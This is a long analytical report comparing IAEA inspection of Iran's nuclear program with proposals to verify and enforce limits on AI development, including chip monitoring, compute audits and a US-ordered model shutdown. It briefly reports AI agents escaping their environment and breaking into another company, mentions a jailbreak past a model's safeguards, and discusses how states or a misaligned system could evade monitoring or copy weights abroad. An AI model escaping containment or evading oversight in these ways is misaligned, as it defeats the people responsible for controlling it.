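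Even so, some access continued that fall. Grossi told the Board in November that Iran had admitted inspectors, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. But Iran let nobody into the bombed sites and did not send the promised report. On November 20 the Board asked Grossi for regular accounts of the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The IAEA had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

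### The war that began in February 2026

On January 29 the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." On February 6 the agency wrote that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent.

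The United States and Iran were also negotiating indirectly in Geneva, and Grossi attended on February 17 and 26 to advise on verification. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time.

This campaign aimed mostly at military targets but also hit some nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 meters from the power reactor at Bushehr.

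Inspectors spent three days at Bushehr in early June, and in the middle of the month Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum in Islamabad on ending the war. But a few days later Iran rejected access to the bombed sites, according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The next day Grossi still insisted that inspections would go ahead.

By Iran's account, the United States broke the memorandum within three weeks by resuming its attacks. Iran allowed no inspections anywhere for the rest of the summer. In August, Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported a new condition set by Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections.

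### What the agency could see in November 2026

In its latest report, circulated on November 13, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The stock contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and Grossi has said it could make as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but nobody has checked this stock for 17 months.

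Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only one site in Iran, the Bushehr power station, most recently from September 12 to 15, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The station runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent. Iran probably has less to hide there than anywhere else in its program, and it needs to stay on good terms with its Russian supplier.

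The table shows how much access Iran has taken away since the United States left the deal.

| What inspectors want to see | Before February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | After the first war | Since February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Regular visits | Regular visits | None | None |
| 60 percent uranium | Not yet produced | Regular checks | None | None |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitored under the deal | None | None | None |
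| Undamaged reactors and laboratories | Regular visits | Regular visits | Visits to most, by arrangement | Bushehr only |
| Undeclared places, at short notice | Yes, sometimes after long disputes | None | None | None |

The new Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP) worried the agency most. The agency wrote in its November report that it "does not know IFEP's exact location." It also does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels where Iran stored its highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If so, Iran may have its most dangerous material and a place to enrich it further inside the same mountain. The plant could also be an empty hall or rubble. Iran has said only that it was attacked.

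Under modified Code 3.1, the agency would have known about the plant as soon as Iran decided to build it. Iran dropped that rule in 2021, so inspectors still had not seen the plant when the war started.

### Iran's reasons

Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. The United States had also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran asked how the agency would keep inspection data from anyone who might misuse it. At the Board meeting on November 19, Iran's delegation asked whether Western pressure for immediate inspections was anything other than "an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack."

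Iran also has a legal argument, which its ambassador presented to the Board in September. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) relies on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can let a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make the obligation impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but was "simply unable to perform them," and pointed out that the IAEA itself had judged Iran too dangerous for its inspectors.

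The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered on November 19 that Iran was pursuing a "stonewalling strategy." They cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In September, they had asked the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. They said the Board had put off doing so at five meetings since June 2025 and that none of the delays had improved Iran's cooperation (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The Council met on the matter on October 27, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

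Iran's security argument is strong for the bombed sites. The United States, one of the four governments asking Iran to open them, had bombed them and was still threatening to do so again. If an inspector confirmed that the uranium was in a particular tunnel, the United States would learn where to aim even if the IAEA leaked nothing, because the agency reports to a Board on which the United States sits. Iran, which has already been attacked twice, faces the same trade-off between openness and security that kept Saddam Hussein's palaces closed.

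The argument is much weaker for everything else. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not affect, and Iran showed that access was possible by admitting inspectors to most of them that fall. In February 2026, the agency offered to examine the design documents for the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. Iran could reply that even the documents might reveal a target. The war cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, because it did so more than four years before the first strikes. Najafi's claim that Iran never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law that suspended cooperation.

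Iran's conditions also keep changing. In August it wanted a wartime protocol, and in early November it wanted an end to American threats. On November 29 Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections as long as it was "unwilling to condemn military attacks" (quoted in Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Grossi had said on the first day of the 2025 war that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, though he did not condemn Israel by name. A condemnation would not make any of the sites safer to visit. Iran seems to be asking for a political concession in exchange for access, as it did in 2021, though it now also has a real reason to be afraid.

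### The threat to leave the treaty

Iranian politicians have threatened for years to follow North Korea out of the NPT, and since the 2025 war they have drafted bills to do so. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, which sets its agenda, and by late November there were several such bills. Ebrahim Azizi, head of parliament's national security committee, said they were all registered and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). None was known to have passed by December 5, 2026.

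Azizi's wording suggests that parliament is not making the decision. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumes. That makes withdrawal a threat meant to deter another attack, and the threat can work only while Iran is still a member.

If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would lose its best legal argument, that its enemies bombed plants under international inspection, and Russia and China would find it harder to defend. It would also have to wait out the three-month notice period. North Korea could do so because its artillery could reach Seoul, which deterred an attack. Iran's missiles and allies failed to prevent two wars, and announcing its withdrawal with ten bombs' worth of uranium in storage would risk a third.

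Iran gives up very little by staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it already withholds nearly everything that withdrawal would let it withhold. A member that admits inspectors to only one power station is in roughly the same position as a state that has left.

### What the strikes achieved

Supporters of the strikes can point to results. Inspectors had watched Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grow for four years and had no power to stop it. The strikes wrecked the plants that were making it, and Iranian officials say the country is no longer enriching.

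But only inspectors could confirm this. In February 2026 the IAEA reported activity at Natanz and Fordow that it could not identify from satellite images, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in 2021 it lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make them. That gap predates the strikes, but it makes their effect harder to judge, because centrifuges that were never at Natanz or Fordow may have survived.

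The uranium is a bigger problem. Before the strikes, the agency knew to within a few kilograms how much there was. A tenth of the stock would be enough for one bomb, so returning inspectors would have to account for more than nine-tenths of it to rule out a missing bomb's worth. If some containers burst or lie under collapsed rock, they may never be able to. Like Iraq with its 200 bombs, Iran would then be unable to prove that missing material no longer exists, and the governments it would have to convince have already gone to war over it.

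The strikes probably delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb, perhaps by a lot, but they also made it much harder to know by how much. If the goal is a lasting halt, the delay was not worth the loss of knowledge, because any agreement to end the program would have to begin with an inventory that nobody can now produce.

Other governments may also have concluded from the strikes that they should not admit inspectors. Iran has publicly drawn that conclusion, but there is little direct evidence so far that anyone else has. Inspection probably did little to help the attackers find their targets, since an exile group had exposed Natanz and Western intelligence had found Fordow, but it did not protect the plants either. Another government could reasonably decide that admitting inspectors gives it no safety from attack. It could also decide that Iran's mistake was to stop just short of a bomb and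 stay there openly for four years. That second lesson might persuade a cautious government to enrich less and a frightened one to build a bomb, as North Korea did.

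## Proposals since 2023 to halt AI development and check compliance

The idea of limiting AI development and inspecting for compliance reached a wide public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The leading developers did not pause. In May, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency like the IAEA to inspect the most advanced projects. Their proposal was aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task.

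Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested an agency to check each country's AI rules and a treaty under which only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed building limits into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working unless someone renews their license. Outsiders could then halt a system without the government's consent by letting the license lapse, though Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that the hardware was not ready. Neither proposal explained in any detail what an inspector would look at, or what would happen if a government refused.

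### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty. The draft is still useful because it is specific enough to show where a reluctant government could resist.

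The proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations.

The time a run takes depends on the number of chips:

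seconds needed = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data center with 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. The draft would therefore require monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s.

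Within 120 days, each member would have to find all the larger clusters on its territory, gather them into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. As in nuclear safeguards, the state would write the initial list itself, so inspectors would also use sales records, interviews and foreign intelligence to find anything missing from it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Iraq showed the need for such a rule in 1991, when it destroyed weapons in secret and then could not prove it.

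Scher and colleagues also want chips kept in fewer places, where they would be "easier to surveil and disable if necessary." A government that fears attack would see that as a reason to refuse. An attacker could use a register of every large data center as a list of targets, and the treaty's staff would have to pass everything they learned to the United States and China. Iran objects to inspection of its bombed nuclear sites for much the same reason.

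### Inspections and informers

Under Article X, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection. In the meantime, foreign officials could search any person or vehicle leaving the site. Such searches would have helped near Fallujah in 1991, when trucks full of enrichment equipment left through another gate. A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, whereas Iran kept inspectors out of the building at Parchin for more than three years.

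The treaty's executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore legally veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. The veto is probably the draft's most serious weakness, because the United States and China are the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other anyway, but American agencies watched Iraq closely in 2002 and still reached the wrong conclusion about its weapons.

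Military and intelligence data centers could also get lighter inspection, with fewer foreigners on site and more automatic monitoring. Governments would surely insist on this, though a military data center is a likely place for a secret AI project.

The draft relies heavily on insiders. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation, treat contracts requiring silence as void, and offer asylum to informers and their families. The NPT has no such provisions, although insiders revealed much that inspectors had missed. Hussein Kamel's defection led Iraq to disclose its biological weapons, and Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for describing Dimona. A government that was cheating would probably not honor its promises to informers, so the protection would mostly help people who had left the country. The draft also provides for interviews with AI researchers but lets their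 home state oversee them. If a government official were in the room, a researcher's testimony would be unconvincing, as the testimony of Iraq's witnesses was.

### Staying out, leaving and the use of force

Israel could keep the IAEA out of Dimona because it never joined the NPT. The draft treaty is meant to make staying out much less attractive. Non-members would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also act against any country that was building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. They would usually start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

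The legal basis for this is doubtful. A treaty cannot impose duties on countries that have not joined it, so Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense. Israel made a similar argument after bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, but the Security Council condemned the raid.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but these precedents are not encouraging either. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after the bombing, and the IAEA lost track of enough enriched uranium for as many as ten bombs after the strikes on Iran. An attack on a data center would destroy chips without revealing whether anyone had a copy of the model elsewhere, and it would probably end the inspections that might have found one.

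A member could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and could cite "extraordinary events," as the NPT also allows. Before leaving, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them under supervision. If the NPT had included this rule, North Korea would have had to surrender its reactor and stored plutonium in 2003. But it would probably have refused, and nobody was willing to fight a war to make it comply.

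Scher and colleagues know this and suggest stronger options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would shut the chips off permanently, or use chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. A state that left the treaty would then lose its chips whether it cooperated or not. But both governments would have to agree to this in advance, and each would be giving its main rival the power to switch off a large part of its economy.

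### Six ways to check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The paper calls them layers because each could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Basic versions exist; secure ones need more research and perhaps new chips |
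| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic matches the declared work | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar readings | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Could fit existing chips; methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything an insider knows | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
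| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and activities | In use already; hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government that demanded a shutdown in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on informers, interviews, spies and what inspectors could see for themselves.

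Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the technology for verifying such agreements needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace it. Future chips might answer signals from servers around the world to confirm their location. Until then, inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

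Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One fairly simple idea is to limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, whereas a finished model answering questions mostly sends out text. An operator with slow cables could therefore keep serving customers but could not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It would not help enforce a demand to shut down a finished model, though, because the model could still run.

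Inspectors could also audit computing time, much as the IAEA audits plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours whose use inspectors have confirmed

A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 percent of the total. To rule out one illegal run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's chip-hours, or more than 99.6 percent if the data center had 100,000 chips. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants. Inspectors would confirm the declared work partly by rerunning some of it, which requires a separate data center that both sides trust with their secrets.

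Checking that chips are off is much easier. Article VII of the draft treaty requires operators to power down any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough, and a person on site can confirm that they have done so. This is the closest the draft comes to a shutdown demand, and a government could convince outsiders that it had complied. But compliance would be expensive, because the same chips also run permitted systems.

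### Visible chips and invisible copies

Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. They need power lines that show up on satellite images. Smaller clusters are less conspicuous. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how useful two methods would be to foreign inspectors.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering it | Satellite and aerial images | Visits |
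|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

The largest clusters could finish an illegal run within the 24 hours' notice given for a challenge inspection, so short-notice visits cannot replace permanent monitoring of big sites.

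Any fixed ceiling on training computation also becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, training a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, but this ban may be harder to enforce than the limits on chips.

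Copies of a model are far harder to find than chips, because a file of weights gives off no heat and takes up almost no space. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring that center closely. This could work if inspectors had been there since training began. If they arrived later, they could not rule out that someone had already copied the weights, just as the IAEA cannot reconstruct what happened while its cameras were off.

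Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the draft's ceiling, and Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using the published ones. The draft would only stop anyone from training these models much further. A government told to shut down a published model could reasonably reply that the rest of the world was running it too.

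Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, but computing may not. In 2020, inspectors found uranium particles in Iran from work done before 2003. A computation leaves heat, which soon fades, and logs, which last only if the operator keeps them. Electricity records might show that a data center was busy but not what it was doing. Inspectors who arrived months after a training run might not find much. Security features inside chips are partly meant to create a more lasting record.

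A model is also easier to restart than a bomb program. A state needs months to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb components, which gives other governments some time to react, but an operator could load a stored model onto idle chips within hours. If a government expelled inspectors from its data centers, other countries would have almost no warning before the system was running again.

Scher and colleagues had hoped their draft would avoid much of this problem by stopping development before anyone trained a dangerous model. They wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgment is already out of date. In 2026 OpenAI expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely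 automating everything is not the future we want*. A treaty signed now would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

By the fall of 2026, some of the strongest calls for a limit came from OpenAI. In August its AI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused part of its development. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He and Sam Altman also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.

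In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

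If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for new models.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase.

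Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes it capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, can make it more capable without improving its text prediction, so a new model could stay within the perplexity limit and still be a large advance.

That gap would matter more in a treaty, because a government resisting a limit would have more reason to exploit it than a lab that had volunteered. Perplexity is also harder to check from outside than the number of chips, since someone has to test the model and confirm that it is the one in use. A limit on training operations avoids that problem but becomes less effective as methods improve. Neither perplexity nor the number of training operations measures danger directly, and limiting them would not stop a system that already exists. Altman and Brockman's proposal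 is for an agreement among companies, so a government that wanted to go further could ignore it.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Most of these designs borrow from nuclear inspection, and critics doubt that they should. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The most common objection is that AI is general-purpose software, which spreads easily and changes faster than treaties can. Private companies lead its development, rather than governments as with the bomb. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about nuclear weapons.

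Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, object more specifically that no instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, such as the sensor readings that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty. A state told to shut down an AI system could therefore dispute whether the system would cause harm, while North Korea could dispute only where its plutonium had come from.

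Belfield replies that advanced AI is more physical than it looks, because it depends on huge data centers and on chips whose supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Hatz summarizes a related 2023 argument by Mauricio Baker, who thought inspectors could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early.

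These replies are convincing for training new models, but less so for a demand to halt an existing one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield also concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to train leading models with less computation or across scattered sites.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because nuclear history shows what fails. One example in the review is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after the two countries could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. A government that demanded a halt to a rival's AI while its own companies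 were ahead would face the same suspicion, even if the danger was real.

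## How governments handled outside claims on their AI, 2024 to 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no foreign government or international body is known to have told a state to shut down an AI system. The closest evidence comes from AI laws, diplomacy, and a June 2026 case in which the United States made an American company switch off its two newest models.

### Exemptions for defense and national security

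The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives regulators some power to halt a system. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer, even a foreign one, to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only from the European market.

But the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whoever operates them, so a contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is also exempt. If the same system also does civilian work, the Act covers that work. Under the EU's treaties, however, national security is each member state's responsibility, and the Commission would have trouble challenging a government that applied that term broadly.

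The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were among the first to sign. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Countries that join also need not apply it to work that protects their national security interests, although that work must still respect international law. The treaty provides for no international inspectors, and each country chooses its own oversight bodies.

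Nuclear safeguards have a military exemption too. A state may take uranium out of inspection to fuel a submarine, for example, but it has to tell the IAEA and agree on arrangements first. The AI exemptions require no such notice, so a government can run an exempt system without telling anyone it exists. This would make a policy of silence like Israel's easy to adopt.

### Washington and Beijing on outside control

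On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would build an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The next day, however, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI.

China sounds more welcoming. In July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its center, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service.

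China gives up little by taking this position. It has a veto in the Security Council, so a central role for the UN would not expose it to binding orders from the Council. Guo did not offer to open Chinese data centers to anyone, and the nuclear protocol that China accepted gives inspectors no physical access to its plants. China may be more willing than the United States to discuss international rules, but there is no sign yet that it is more willing to be inspected.

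### The shutdown of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding weaknesses in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on June 11.

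| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, morning | Officials try for hours to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model, without success |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government phones and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
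| June 26 | The department lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is back |

An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported the 90-minute deadline, which passed with the models still running. Anthropic resisted the phone calls, then complied within five hours of a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says the letter set the 90-minute deadline, but Anthropic would have missed that deadline as well.

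Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used either model, but it did not order a shutdown. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data, which could allow a narrower response next time.

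Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, and by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker reports of misuse. On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, citing "significant progress," according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 returned after more than 18 days offline.

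The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said it made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and all of them could reproduce the only working attack in Amazon's report.

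The government and the company were in the same country, and officials had been able to test Fable 5 before its release. Two rival states would share less evidence and have more reason to distrust each other, so they could argue about the danger for months.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export license. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

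Critics mainly doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on foreigners inside the United States applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to them. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also relied on a provision covering military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

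The government's best reply is that access to a model could give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival company asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the finished software, yet the rule on foreigners in the United States still exempts finished software.

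Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible, since a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. He also objects that the order set no standards for when the government may switch a model off.

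The critics seem to have the stronger argument about foreigners inside the United States, but no court settled the question before Fable 5 came back. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said companies now knew that the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

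The legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, because the government wanted it and the company obeyed. A government that did not want to shut a system down could use the same doubts as an excuse, saying that it had no legal power to switch off a private company's model at a foreign request and that its legislature would need time to pass a law giving it that power.

### How much of a halt it was

The June order shows that a government can get a commercial AI model taken offline within hours. The government needed only a company within its jurisdiction that feared the penalties, not inspectors, special chips or a new law. If a government faced a demand to shut down a similar model and the model kept running, the government would usually have chosen to let it run.

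The exceptions include models with published weights and, perhaps, a misaligned system that had copied itself to computers abroad. A government could certainly stop a system that belonged to its own army or intelligence services, but it would be giving up one of its own capabilities rather than imposing a loss on a company.

The halt also fell far short of what a shutdown demand would require. Anthropic stopped offering the models but kept the weights, and the restriction covered only foreign nationals, so American employees could lawfully have kept using the models inside the company. Foreign customers could tell immediately that the service had stopped, but they could not check whether anyone in the United States was still running the models. A government that copied this approach could satisfy the visible part of a shutdown demand in an evening and keep the system for its own use. It could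 also reverse the halt quickly. Fable 5 was available again the day after the department lifted its controls.

Foreign governments had no part in the decision. CEPA, a research group that works on US-European relations, describes anger among Europeans who lost access without warning. Rasser argues that such unpredictability gives allies a reason to reduce their dependence on American technology. If they do so by building powerful models of their own, anyone demanding a shutdown in the future might have to persuade more governments.

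### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government had already clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on its models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use them for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the Pentagon gave the company a few days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either use a defense production law to take effective control of the technology or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American firm.

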